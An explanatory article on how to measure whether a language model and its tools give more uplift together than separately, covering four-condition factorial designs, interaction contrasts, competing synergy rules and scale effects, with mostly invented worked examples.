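# Measuring whether a language model and its tools give more uplift together than apart

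## Uplift and the four conditions needed to compare it

In research on AI risk, uplift is how much some form of help improves success on a task over a stated baseline. The help is usually a large language model, and the tasks are often hazardous, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Developers use uplift measurements when deciding how to release a model and what safeguards to put around it.

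But people seldom use a language model by itself. The model may search the web, run code or operate a specialist scientific program, and the user may also run the same programs directly. A model and a program might help more together than we would expect from their separate contributions. They might also duplicate each other, so that someone who has one gains little from the other. To tell these cases apart, we need a precise definition of uplift, four experimental conditions and some statistics.

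### A gain over what?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in the harm a person could do when one of the most advanced models is added to the ordinary tools anyone can use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, a team led from Amazon) gives a similar definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It calls the increase "counterfactual" because the comparison is with what the same person would have managed without the model. Nobody can observe one person both with and without the model at the same moment, so experimenters compare groups.

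The term "uplift" has more meanings than these two definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations for experiments that assign people to conditions by chance, lists several that conflict. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term for bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for changes between one version of a model and the next. The guidelines recommend the neutral term "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes an improvement and the real effect may be zero or negative. That objection is fair, and the simplest remedy is to let uplift take negative values. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that uplift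 is not well defined and is therefore hard to measure, though it becomes clearer once a study describes the actor, the motive and the resources.

Uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose that 60% of participants complete a task with both a language model and a search engine, 40% with the search engine alone, and 10% with neither. The uplift from having both is 50 percentage points compared with having neither, but 20 points compared with having the search engine alone. Both figures are correct for the same model, task and participants.

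This matters for the most common kind of control group, which has internet access only. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants without the model could use a traditional search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a "human alone" condition in which people have web search, documentation and other ordinary resources, because they argue that a weaker comparison would artificially lower unassisted performance. This is sensible for judging risk, since a real attacker also has a search engine. But a search engine is a tool, which the label "human alone" obscures. A trial of this kind measures what a model adds to search. It does not measure what search adds to a model, or how the model would perform without search. And if the search engine shows answers written by a language model above its results, the control group receives part of the treatment.

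*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out a second ambiguity in "baseline". Some researchers use the word to mean a control group and others to mean an earlier measurement of the same people, and the two are not equivalent. The Amazon-led study includes both. It compares people who planned with the model to people who planned without it. It also compares the plans one group wrote without the model on the first day to the same group's revisions with the model on a second day. No group revised its plans without the model, so this second comparison cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of another day's work.

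Baselines also differ between users. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without a stated population, even if the study behind it is sound.

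### Tools, agents and conditions

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, a server runs the program and returns the output, and the model continues its answer with that output in its context. Search engines, calculators and Python interpreters fit the definition. Tools can gather information from the environment, change the environment or perform computations, and a search engine does at least two of these.

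Their definition covers only tools that a model calls. Comparing a model with a tool also requires knowing what the tool achieves without a model, so it is more useful to define a tool slightly more broadly, as a program outside the model that the model or a person can call.

An agent is a language model run in a loop where it can call tools and act on what they return. It might run a program, read the error message, correct its input and try again. Definitions vary. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes planning and memory in its definition, whereas Wang and colleagues doubt that a model which only uses a calculator counts as an agent. Under either definition, an agent is already a model with tools. An experiment that "adds a tool" to an agent usually adds one more program to a set that may include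 web search and code execution, so a report of the result has to list the whole set.

A condition, or arm, is one combination of model and tool access that an experiment tests. Two conditions make a clean comparison when they differ only in that access, which means the participants come from the same population, the tasks and time limits match, and the graders apply the same standard.

Biological design tools, specialist programs that predict or propose biological sequences or structures, prompt most of the concern about combinations. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, June 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released worldwide since 2019. The count comes from the Global Risk Index, an earlier survey by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It includes many kinds of tools and is a weak indicator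 of danger. The index assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and placed 13 of them in its category of highest concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

These programs also generally require more expertise than a search engine, which anyone can use by typing a question. A biological tool may have no graphical interface, and its user often has to choose the right program, work from a command line, prepare input data, write scripts and interpret technical output. A novice may therefore get almost nothing from a powerful tool. If a language model can operate the tool, the tool's value to that novice could change a great deal, and testing the novice with the tool alone would not reveal this.

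### What a single test leaves out

Most tests of what language models know about biology are sets of questions. Lee and colleagues observe that such tests measure what a model knows rather than how it can apply that knowledge, and that they are generally a poor guide to risk. A model that fails a calculation from memory may complete it easily once it can call the right program. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a model and its tools together may have capabilities that are not readily apparent when evaluators test either alone. The Forum bases this statement on consultation with experts rather than experimental results, so it is a reason to run the experiment.

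Testing the full system solves this problem but doesn't show how much the model and its tools each contribute. Suppose an agent with a design program succeeds in 60% of attempts. Any competent user might have reached 60% with the same program, or the model might have reached it with no program at all. It's also possible that the two together succeed more often than either would alone. These explanations call for different safeguards. If the program accounts for nearly all of the success, for example, restricting the model achieves little.

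Lee and colleagues faced a version of this difficulty in a case study where agents operated a protein design program. They wanted to evaluate the agents rather than the program, so they scored whether each agent carried out the steps of the workflow and did not assess whether the resulting proteins would function. This is a reasonable way to examine the agent's part, but determining how much each component contributes to the final outcome requires testing further conditions.

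### The four conditions

One model and one tool can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The letter p stands for the success rate in each.

| | Tool absent | Tool present |
|---|---|---|
| **Model absent** | p0 | pT |
| **Model present** | pM | pMT |

An experiment that tests every combination in this way has a factorial design. The meaning of the top row depends on who does the task. In a trial with human participants, a person does the task in all four cells, and p0 is the rate people achieve unaided. In a test of an autonomous agent, nobody is left to do the task when the model is removed, so p0 is usually zero by construction, and a person or a fixed script has to run the tool to measure pT. Because the top row means different things in the two kinds of study, their figures should not be put in the same table.

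The four rates separate three questions that discussions of uplift often run together.

- How much do the model and the tool add over having neither? The answer is the joint uplift, pMT − p0.
- How much does the model add for someone who already has the tool? This is a conditional uplift, pMT − pT. The same question about the tool has the answer pMT − pM.
- Does the combination exceed its parts? The interaction contrast, pMT − pM − pT + p0, is the amount by which the joint uplift exceeds the sum of the two separate uplifts.

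Three invented cases show how far the answers can diverge. All rates are percentages, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Case | p0 | pM | pT | pMT | Joint uplift | Model's uplift given the tool | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 | +25 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | −35 |

The full system scores the same in every row, and so does the unaided baseline, so the joint uplift is always 50 points. In case A, the separate uplifts are 15 points for the model and 10 for the tool, which add up to only 25. In case B, they are 30 and 20, which add up to the joint uplift. In case C, the model and the tool largely substitute for each other.

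In Case B, the model adds 30 points whether or not the tool is present, so the two do not reinforce each other. A trial with a tool-only control group would show the 30 points added with the tool but not the 30 points added without it, and a reader might mistake this large effect for reinforcement. The interaction contrast can be rearranged as (pMT − pT) − (pM − p0), which is the model's uplift with the tool minus its uplift without it. Joint uplift and conditional uplift each need two of the four conditions. The interaction contrast needs all four, but an internet-only trial, where search is the tool, supplies only pT and pMT.

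Vaccaro and colleagues also separate uplift from synergy, but they define synergy differently. They recommend testing at least three conditions (people with ordinary resources, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system) and count synergy when the combination beats the better of the first two. Because their design compares the human with the AI, it does not isolate the contribution of a search engine or any other tool. Their rule is also sometimes more lenient than the interaction contrast. If it were applied to a model and a tool, case B would count as synergy because 60% is more than 40%. The result expected from combining the parts depends on which of several rules one adopts.

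### The statistics in plain words

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, or by the number of participants if each attempts the task once. If 24 of 40 attempts succeed, the rate is 60%. Two rates can be compared by their difference or their ratio. An increase from 20% to 60% is a difference of 40 percentage points and a ratio of 3. An increase from 1% to 5% is a difference of 4 points but a ratio of 5, so which effect is larger can depend on the measure.

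Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as their main metric because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. The ratio has no finite value when the baseline is zero, and they treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability, meaning that people who could not do the task now can. But if the true baseline rate were 5%, a group of 40 independent attempts would still contain no successes about one time in eight, so a small sample can make an existing capability look new.

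Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 50% is odds of 1 and a rate of 80% is odds of 4. Changes near the top of the scale can look small as differences in percentage points but large in odds. A rise from 80% to 94% adds only 14 points, but it multiplies the odds by about four, as does a rise from 50% to 80%. Odds are common in this field because logistic regression, a standard method for analysing success-or-failure outcomes, uses them.

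Every measured rate is uncertain, because repeating the attempts would give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. For 24 successes in 40 attempts, the usual approximation gives a range of roughly 45% to 75%.

An interaction exists when the effect of one component depends on whether the other is present. It is harder to measure than a simple difference because its estimate combines the uncertainty of four rates instead of two. In case A, with 40 independent attempts in each condition, the model's uplift given the tool is 40 points, with an interval from about 20 to 60. The interaction contrast is 25 points, with an interval from about −1 to 51. The experiment therefore establishes the model's uplift but leaves some doubt about whether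 the model and tool together give more uplift than the sum of their separate uplifts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists underpowered interaction tests among the common threats to such studies. It gives the example of a trial that is designed to detect an overall effect and has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference in that effect between novices and experts.

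Whether the model and tool interact also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. In case B, the model adds 30 points with or without the tool, so there is no interaction when uplift is measured as a difference. When it is measured as a ratio, the interaction is negative, because the model multiplies success by four without the tool but only by two with it.

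## What counts as the sum of the parts

To claim that a model and a tool achieve more together than apart, a researcher needs to predict what the pair would achieve if neither made the other more useful. This is the no-synergy prediction, and synergy is a combined result above it. Pharmacologists, epidemiologists and psychologists have faced the same problem with pairs of drugs, exposures and experimental treatments, and they have settled on different rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

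In a hypothetical experiment, 10% of attempts at a task succeed with neither component (p0), 20% with the tool only (pT), 30% with the model only (pM) and 45% with both (pMT). These are the true rates, with no sampling error.

| Rule | Formula for the expected pMT | Prediction | Is 45% synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single component | the larger of pM and pT | 30% | Yes |
| Independent action (Bliss) | 1 − (1 − pM)(1 − pT) / (1 − p0) | 37.8% | Yes |
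| Additive | pM + pT − p0 | 40% | Yes |
| Constant odds ratio | expected odds = oM × oT / o0, where o = p / (1 − p) | 49.1% | No |
| Constant risk ratio | pM × pT / p0 | 60% | No |

### Rules that count rescued attempts

The reason for the best-single rule is that a person with both components could use just the better one. Pharmacologists call this rule the highest single agent, and Vaccaro and colleagues apply it to people and AI systems. It sets a low bar, because two components that solve different problems will together score higher than the better one even if neither makes the other more useful.

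Chester Bliss proposed independent action in 1939 for mixtures of poisons. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives his example of an organism exposed to two compounds that attack different vital systems. The organism lives only if it survives both, so its chance of survival is the product of the two survival rates. For a task, failure takes the place of survival. An attempt fails only if neither component makes it succeed, so the two failure rates are multiplied.

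The textbook formula, which *What is synergy?* gives as y1 + y2 − y1y2, has no term for a baseline. Entering 30% and 20% directly gives 44%, which is too high because it counts the unaided successes twice. The version in the table counts them once. Of the 90% of attempts that fail unaided, seven in nine still fail with the model and eight in nine still fail with the tool. Multiplying 90% by both fractions gives a failure rate of 62.2%, so the success rate is 37.8%.

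The additive rule adds the separate uplifts, 20 points for the model and 10 for the tool, to the baseline of 10%, which predicts 40%. A result that matches this prediction exactly has an interaction contrast of zero. The ordinary linear analysis of factorial experiments uses this rule, and Kenneth Rothman is its best-known advocate in epidemiology.

These three predictions differ only in how far the successes overlap. In an example with 100 attempts, 10 succeed unaided, the tool alone would make another 10 succeed, and the model alone would make another 20 succeed. If the model's 20 include all 10 of the tool's, having both gives 30 successes, which is the best-single prediction. If the two sets have no attempts in common, having both gives 40. Independent action assumes that they overlap by chance, which puts about 2.2 attempts in both sets and gives 37.8 successes. On real tasks the overlap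 is probably larger than chance, because an easy version of a task tends to be easy with either the tool or the model. Independent action would then be a slightly demanding test for synergy and could miss some of it.

The name a study gives its rule can be wrong, so a reader needs the formula as well as the cut-off for synergy. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, a laboratory study of two plant extracts, reports "Bliss" scores and describes the model as multiplicative, but its formula adds the two effects and subtracts the control, which is the additive rule. The study also counts a departure of less than 10 points on a percentage scale as no synergy, so the 5-point excess in the invented experiment would not have counted as synergy.

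### Rules that multiply

The constant risk ratio assumes that each part multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor. The model alone triples the rate and the tool alone doubles it, so the two together should multiply it by six, giving 60%. The constant odds ratio applies the same reasoning to odds. The baseline odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tool multiplies them by 2.25 and the model by 3.86, so the expected odds are 0.964, or a success rate of 49.1%.

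Both rules became popular largely through epidemiology. Some case–control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not, can estimate only odds ratios. Logistic regression also produces an odds-ratio interaction automatically. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) suspect that researchers report odds-ratio interactions more out of convenience than careful thought. They cite a review of 75 studies from leading journals, in which 61% of the studies assessed some kind of interaction but only one reported an additive measure.

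When the baseline is low, the multiplying rules require a very high combined result to show synergy. If the separate uplifts stay at 20 and 10 points but p0 drops from 10% to 1%, the additive prediction falls to 31%, while the constant odds ratio gives 76% and the constant risk ratio gives 231%, which is impossible. A study of novices at a hard task may well have such a baseline, and under a constant risk ratio no result could then count as synergy.

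A risk ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. In the invented experiment, the failure rates are 90%, 80% and 70%. Applying the constant-ratio rule to them gives an expected failure rate of 62.2%, or 37.8% success, the same result as independent action. The same rule applied to the success rates gives 60%. Odds ratios do not have this problem, because swapping successes and failures only inverts the ratio. They also never predict a rate above 100%.

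### Dose equivalence

All five rules treat a component as present or absent. In the 1920s, the pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe developed an alternative that works with amounts. It starts from the idea that a drug cannot be synergistic with itself, because two half doses make one dose. Suppose a dose D1 of one drug alone produces the same effect as a dose D2 of another drug alone. Then any mixture of smaller doses d1 and d2 for which d1/D1 + d2/D2 = 1 should also produce that effect.

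For an agent, the doses could be numbers of tool calls. Say an agent reaches 40% success with either 10 searches alone or 20 runs of a code interpreter alone. Loewe's rule predicts that 5 searches and 10 code runs together will also give 40%. If 3 searches and 5 code runs are enough, the doses sum to 3/10 + 5/20 = 0.55, which is less than 1, so the tools achieve more together than equivalent amounts of either would alone.

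Dose additivity requires success rates at several doses of each component alone. Independent action doesn't, so it is easier to compute, as *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* points out. The experiment with rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% tested only one level of the tool and one of the model, so we can't tell how much of the tool alone would reach 45%, or whether any amount would.

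The two approaches can also disagree when the data allow both. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* goes back to the original papers and finds that the approaches were never really rivals, because Bliss had in mind drugs with different targets and Loewe had in mind drugs with the same target. Something similar probably holds for AI tools. Two search engines supply the same kind of help, so more of one can replace some of the other, and dose equivalence is a natural measure. Dose equivalence is harder to apply to a search engine and a protein design program, because it is hard to say how many searches the program is equivalent to.

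### The relative excess risk due to interaction

Epidemiologists often have risk ratios but no absolute risks, and they still want to know whether two exposures exceed additivity. For this they use the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = pMT/p0 − pM/p0 − pT/p0 + 1

In the invented experiment this is 4.5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, which equals the interaction contrast (5 points) divided by the baseline (10 points). A positive value therefore means that the combination exceeds the additive prediction.

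The size of RERI is harder to interpret than its sign. If every rate in the experiment were 5 points lower, the interaction contrast would still be 5 points, but RERI would double to 1 because the baseline would be halved. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with invented risks for men and women that give the same interaction contrast but RERIs of 1 and 2. RERI is undefined when p0 is zero.

Some researchers calculate RERI from odds ratios, which works only when the outcome is rare in all four conditions. In the experiment, success reached 45%, so it was not rare. The odds ratios are 7.36 for both components, 3.86 for the model and 2.25 for the tool, and they give a RERI of 2.26 instead of 0.5. Anyone who puts odds ratios from a logistic regression into the formula could make this mistake.

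VanderWeele and Knol use thresholds of the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) to test whether some individuals would have the outcome with both exposures but not with only one. The question goes back to a model of causation that Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. In this model, an outcome follows from a sufficient cause made up of several component causes. If neither exposure ever prevents the outcome in anyone, a RERI above 0 is enough to show that such individuals exist. Without that assumption, the RERI must exceed 1. To show that some of these individuals would also avoid the outcome if they had neither exposure, again without the assumption, the RERI must exceed 2.

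In the 100 attempts, at least 5 of the 45 successes needed both components, because without such successes the total could not exceed 40, however the components' separate successes overlapped. This holds only if neither component ever spoils an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. That assumption is safe for smoking and lung cancer but doubtful for language models, since a confident wrong answer can mislead someone who was on the right track. With a RERI of 0.5, the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, though the mistaken figure of 2.26 would have made it seem unnecessary.

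### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Psychologists have worried about a different problem, that the measured outcome may not be what the researcher cares about. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory test in which recall drops further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Recall only reflects the quality of the stored information, and the relation between the two need not be a straight line, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily show that people forget faster in that condition. Of the four possible relations Loftus drew, two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

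An interaction is removable if rescaling the results can eliminate it without changing their order. The 5-point contrast in the invented experiment is removable, because replacing the rates 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% with the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps the order and makes the contrast 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. A similar replacement exists whenever each component helps alone and the combination beats both, so synergy between two components that are each useful is always removable.

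Changing the scale cannot remove a crossover interaction, in which a component helps in one setting and hurts in the other. Suppose success is 20% with neither component, 15% with the model only, 30% with the tool only and 50% with both. The model lowers success by 5 points without the tool and raises it by 20 points with it, and no order-preserving scale can turn a loss into a gain. This result would be much firmer evidence that the tool changes what the model contributes than an interaction that a change of scale could remove.

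The case where one component has no effect alone lies between these. An example might be a specialist program that a novice cannot operate, which makes no difference to success until a model is there to run it. VanderWeele and Knol note that such "pure" interactions do not depend on the scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, are more cautious and call them borderline, because the claim requires the component's effect alone to be exactly zero. An experiment can easily miss a small effect when nearly everyone fails. Even if novices score 0% both with and without the program, it may still have brought them closer to success.

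Removable interactions are common. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and classed only 4 as nonremovable. When they gave 100 students and academics a removable interaction to interpret, 4 recognised the problem.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, add that an unmeasured step between cause and outcome can produce the same ambiguity. They imagine runners who train more if they register early for a race, and also train more if they have a partner. The two effects on training add up, but extra training has diminishing returns, so a partner saves late registrants 5 minutes and early registrants only 1. Likewise, the model and the tool might each save a fixed amount of time, but this would affect success only for people close to the deadline.

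How far this undermines a finding of synergy depends on the claim. Loftus argued that response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about something underlying it. In risk assessment, though, the success rate often matters for its own sake, and when it does, the scale is not arbitrary. 45 successes in 100 are 5 more than the additive prediction, whatever another scale would show. But those 5 extra successes don't establish that the model and tool work together in some deeper sense, such as the model making the tool more powerful.

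### Floors, ceilings and rubric points

Task difficulty alone can determine whether a model and a tool appear to give more uplift together than the sum of their separate uplifts. Suppose each multiplies the odds of success by four, whether or not the other is present, and three teams test them on tasks of different difficulty. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are in percentage points.

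| Task | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | +7.1 |
| Medium | 20 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Easy | 50 | 80 | 94.1 | −15.9 |

The team with the hard task would report additive synergy and the team with the easy task would report the opposite, even though the components have the same effect on the odds of success in both tasks. Additive synergy is impossible on the easy task because the additive prediction is 110%, so even a perfect score with both components would leave a contrast of −10 percentage points. Benchmark designers who drop tasks that models already solve, or tasks that nobody solves, also influence whether later studies find synergy.

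With a rubric, the contrast also depends on how many points each level earns. Suppose graders sort written plans into four levels, from unusable to complete, and the typical plan is at the lowest level with neither component, the second with the tool, the third with the model and the top with both. If the levels earn 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, the contrast is zero. If a complete plan earns 5 points instead, the contrast is +2. If the levels earn 0, 2, 3 and 4, it is −1. A pass mark has an even larger effect. If only complete plans pass, the combination passes and each component alone fails, which looks like perfect synergy. But if the pass mark is lowered to include any usable plan, either component is enough and the second adds nothing.

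Ratios of rubric scores depend on where the scale puts zero. If 10, 20, 30 and 45 are average scores instead of percentages, the constant ratio predicts 60 for the combination, and 45 falls well short. If every plan then gets 40 extra points for being legible and on topic, the averages become 50, 60, 70 and 85, the prediction becomes 84, and the combination shows synergy. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose therefore works only if a score of zero means no achievement.

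### Does the additive scale suit decisions?

Epidemiologists have a practical argument for the additive scale. In one of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people without a certain gene variant and from 4% to 9% in people with it. With 100 doses, a doctor could cure 3 extra people without the variant or 5 extra people with it. The risk ratios are 2.5 and 2.25, so a doctor who went by ratios would choose the wrong group. The two scales also disagree in real data on lung cancer. The risk per 1,000 people was about 1 with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 7 with asbestos alone, 10 with smoking alone and 45 with both. The risk with both is three times the additive prediction of 15 but below the constant-ratio prediction of 58.

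*Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) reports that by 2007 STROBE, a widely used reporting guideline for epidemiology, had described a consensus that the additive scale is better for public-health and clinical decisions. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) also find that recent work favours the additive scale.

The argument carries over to uplift if the people being compared resemble the people in the experiment. Suppose a developer can deny its model to 100 would-be attackers, and must choose between those with the tool and those without it. Denying the model prevents 25 successes among people with the tool (45 minus 20) and 20 among people without it (30 minus 10). The difference of 5 is the interaction contrast. Comparing ratios would again lead the developer to choose the wrong group, because the model multiplies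 success by 2.25 with the tool and by 3 without it.

The public-health argument supports additivity for the number of harmful events, but a test usually measures an earlier step. If, in every condition, one success in 50 leads to harm, the contrast shrinks by a factor of 50 and keeps its sign. If harm instead requires two independent stages, each with the same success rate as the test, the rates are squared. Components that were additive on the test, at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, then give 1%, 4%, 9% and 16%, with a contrast of +4 points, so an additive result on a single task does not guarantee additive risk. VanderWeele and Knol accept that the public-health argument is much weaker for continuous scores, which do not count events.

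Ratios and odds also have empirical support. Spiegelman and VanderWeele (2017), in *Evaluating Public Health Interventions*, discuss evidence that multiplicative models often fit health data well, with few interactions left over. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 meta-analyses, each pooling several studies of the same question. Risk differences varied detectably between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses, and odds ratios did in 35%. If effects are more stable on the odds scale, an odds ratio from a trial of students would be a better guide to another population than a difference in percentage points. But VanderWeele and Knol warn that the gap may only reflect differences in statistical power, and evidence from medicine gives limited reason to expect the same of language models and tools.

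The additive scale is better for counting successes in a population like the one tested, but the odds scale may be better for predicting what happens when the baseline changes.

### Choosing the yardstick in advance

VanderWeele and Knol show that if both components have any effect, an interaction must exist on at least one of the additive and ratio scales. A researcher who is free to choose the scale afterwards can therefore nearly always find one, given enough data. The choice has to come before the results, and it should follow from the decision that the study will inform:

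- If the decision depends on how many attempts succeed, use the additive prediction on success rates.
- If the only question is whether having both components beats having the better one, use the best single component.
- If the components are alternative routes to the same result, and the question is whether the combination does more than give people two chances, use independent action.
- If the aim is to carry the result over to people or tasks with a different baseline, use the constant odds ratio.
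- Use the constant risk ratio only when all the rates are low and there is a reason to expect multiplication, as in a task with two steps that each depend on a different component.
- Use dose equivalence when the study varies the amount of each component.

The study plan should state the formula in full, the pass mark, the treatment of the baseline and the smallest excess that would count as synergy. It should also name a second scale as a check. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures, and *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (2026) advises using two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The plan still has to say which result determines whether there is synergy. If additivity is the main scale and odds are the check, the invented experiment shows synergy of 5 points, but its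 result is 4 points below the constant-odds prediction.

Fewer rules can be used in tests of autonomous agents. When p0 is zero by construction, RERI and both multiplying rules require division by zero, so only the best single component, independent action and the additive prediction remain.

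## Why tools and models reinforce, replace or hinder each other

Giving a model a tool changes its success rate in two ways. Some attempts that would have failed now succeed, and some that would have succeeded now fail. Let r be the share of the model's failures that become successes with the tool, and s the share of its successes that become failures. Then

pMT − pM = (1 − pM) × r − pM × s

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems alone, and adding a tool rescues 50% of its failed attempts (r) and spoils 10% of its successful ones (s). The score rises 20 points from rescued attempts and falls 6 from spoiled ones. A study that reports only the net gain of 14 points shows neither effect.

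Synergy also depends on what the tool adds without the model, pT − p0. If the tool adds more with the model than without it, the two reinforce each other. If it adds less because the model already provides the same help, one replaces the other. If s exceeds r, the tool hinders the model. Each pattern has several causes, and knowing them helps predict whether a result will hold for another model or task.

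### The model operates the tool

A specialist program gives no uplift on its own to a novice who can't operate it (pT = p0), so any gain from adding it to the model is synergy on the additive scale. To produce that gain, the model has to translate the novice's plain-language goal into the strict input the program accepts.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models do this kind of translation, using puzzles such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model had to produce a valid arrangement or correctly state that none exists. With the tool switched on, it could run Python code for up to eight rounds, and the code could call solvers, which are programs that search for an arrangement satisfying a list of constraints. Solvers can't read English, so the model had to write the constraints.

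On the harder of the two puzzle sets, three models had similar scores without solvers and very different scores with them. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 42.6% to 77.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 39.5% to 41.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 39.5% to 36.5%. All three had the same solvers, so the difference probably comes from how well each model used them. A model's unaided score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain from a tool.

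A model using a tool may pick the wrong program, write faulty input or misread the result. Mistranslating the problem into the program's input is the hardest of these errors to notice, because the program then returns a valid answer to a different question.

### The tool checks and the model repairs

Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and unit tests for code can show whether a draft is right, but they don't write drafts. The model submits a draft, receives a verdict and often an error message, and revises. A checker doesn't help without drafts to check, so pT again equals p0.

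Adding a checker can greatly increase a model's chance of success even if no single draft improves. Suppose each draft is correct 20% of the time, independently of the others. A model alone can write eight drafts, but if it can't tell which are correct, its chance of submitting a correct one stays at 20%. With a perfect checker, it can submit the first draft that passes, so it succeeds if at least one of the eight is correct. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The real gain will be smaller if the drafts all share the same mistake, and larger if the checker's error messages help the model fix its mistakes. A checker that tests the wrong property will pass bad drafts, causing the model to stop too early.

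A checking tool also reduces how much the model has to memorise. *T1* (2025) gives the example of verifying that a + b = c. Without a calculator, the model has to memorise the whole table of sums, and a calculator removes that need. The paper concludes that even small models can become reliable at the task. The result is for an idealised learner, and a real small model still has to call the calculator correctly.

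Repair takes several rounds. When Pati and colleagues replayed their records as if each model had stopped after four rounds instead of eight, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. Many of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's successes came after the fourth round, while Llama 3.3 70B reached its full score within two. The models ran without this limit, and they might have planned better if they had been told to finish in four rounds. Even so, an experiment that allows only a few tool calls could miss much of the combined effect.

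### Each removes a different bottleneck

Some tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. For example, a task might have two independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success without help. The model raises the first step's chance to 80% and doesn't affect the second, while the tool does the reverse.

| Condition | Step one | Step two | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 4% |
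| Model only | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Tool only | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The combination has a success rate of 64% and the additive prediction is 28%, so the interaction contrast is +36 points. The result is also well above the 26.5% predicted by independent action and the 46.5% predicted by a constant odds ratio. It exactly matches the prediction from a constant risk ratio, because each component multiplies the success rate by four whether or not the other is present.

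Neither component makes the other better at its own step. The synergy comes entirely from requiring both steps to succeed, so it depends on the scoring, as it does with a rubric. If graders give half credit for each step, the average scores are 20, 50, 50 and 80, which are additive.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a real example of this division of labour. In one geometry problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon could exist. It first derived an equation that such a polygon must satisfy, then wrote a short Python program to test all 10,000 pairs. The interpreter had nothing to run until the model found the equation, and testing every pair in prose would have been impractical. The steps are less independent than in the invented task, though, because a wrong equation would have made the computation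 useless.

### The model already knows what the tool supplies

Search results add nothing when the model can already answer the question. Suppose a model alone can answer 40 of 100 factual questions, a fixed search script alone can answer 45, and both can answer 30 of the same questions. With neither, the score is zero. If the combination answers every question that either could answer and no others, it scores 55, against an additive prediction of 85. The contrast is −30 because the additive prediction counts the 30 shared questions twice.

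A stronger model might know 80 of the answers, including 42 of the 45 that the script can find. The same search engine would then add only 3 answers, down from 15 with the weaker model, because most of what it finds would be redundant.

On hard tasks, a stronger model can have the opposite effect. It leaves fewer failures for the tool to rescue, but it also uses the tool better, which raises r. The figures below are invented and assume that the tool never turns a success into a failure.

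| Task | Model | Success alone (pM) | Failures rescued (r) | Tool adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weaker | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
| Easy | Stronger | 95% | 80% | 4 points |
| Hard | Weaker | 5% | 10% | 9.5 points |
| Hard | Stronger | 30% | 70% | 49 points |

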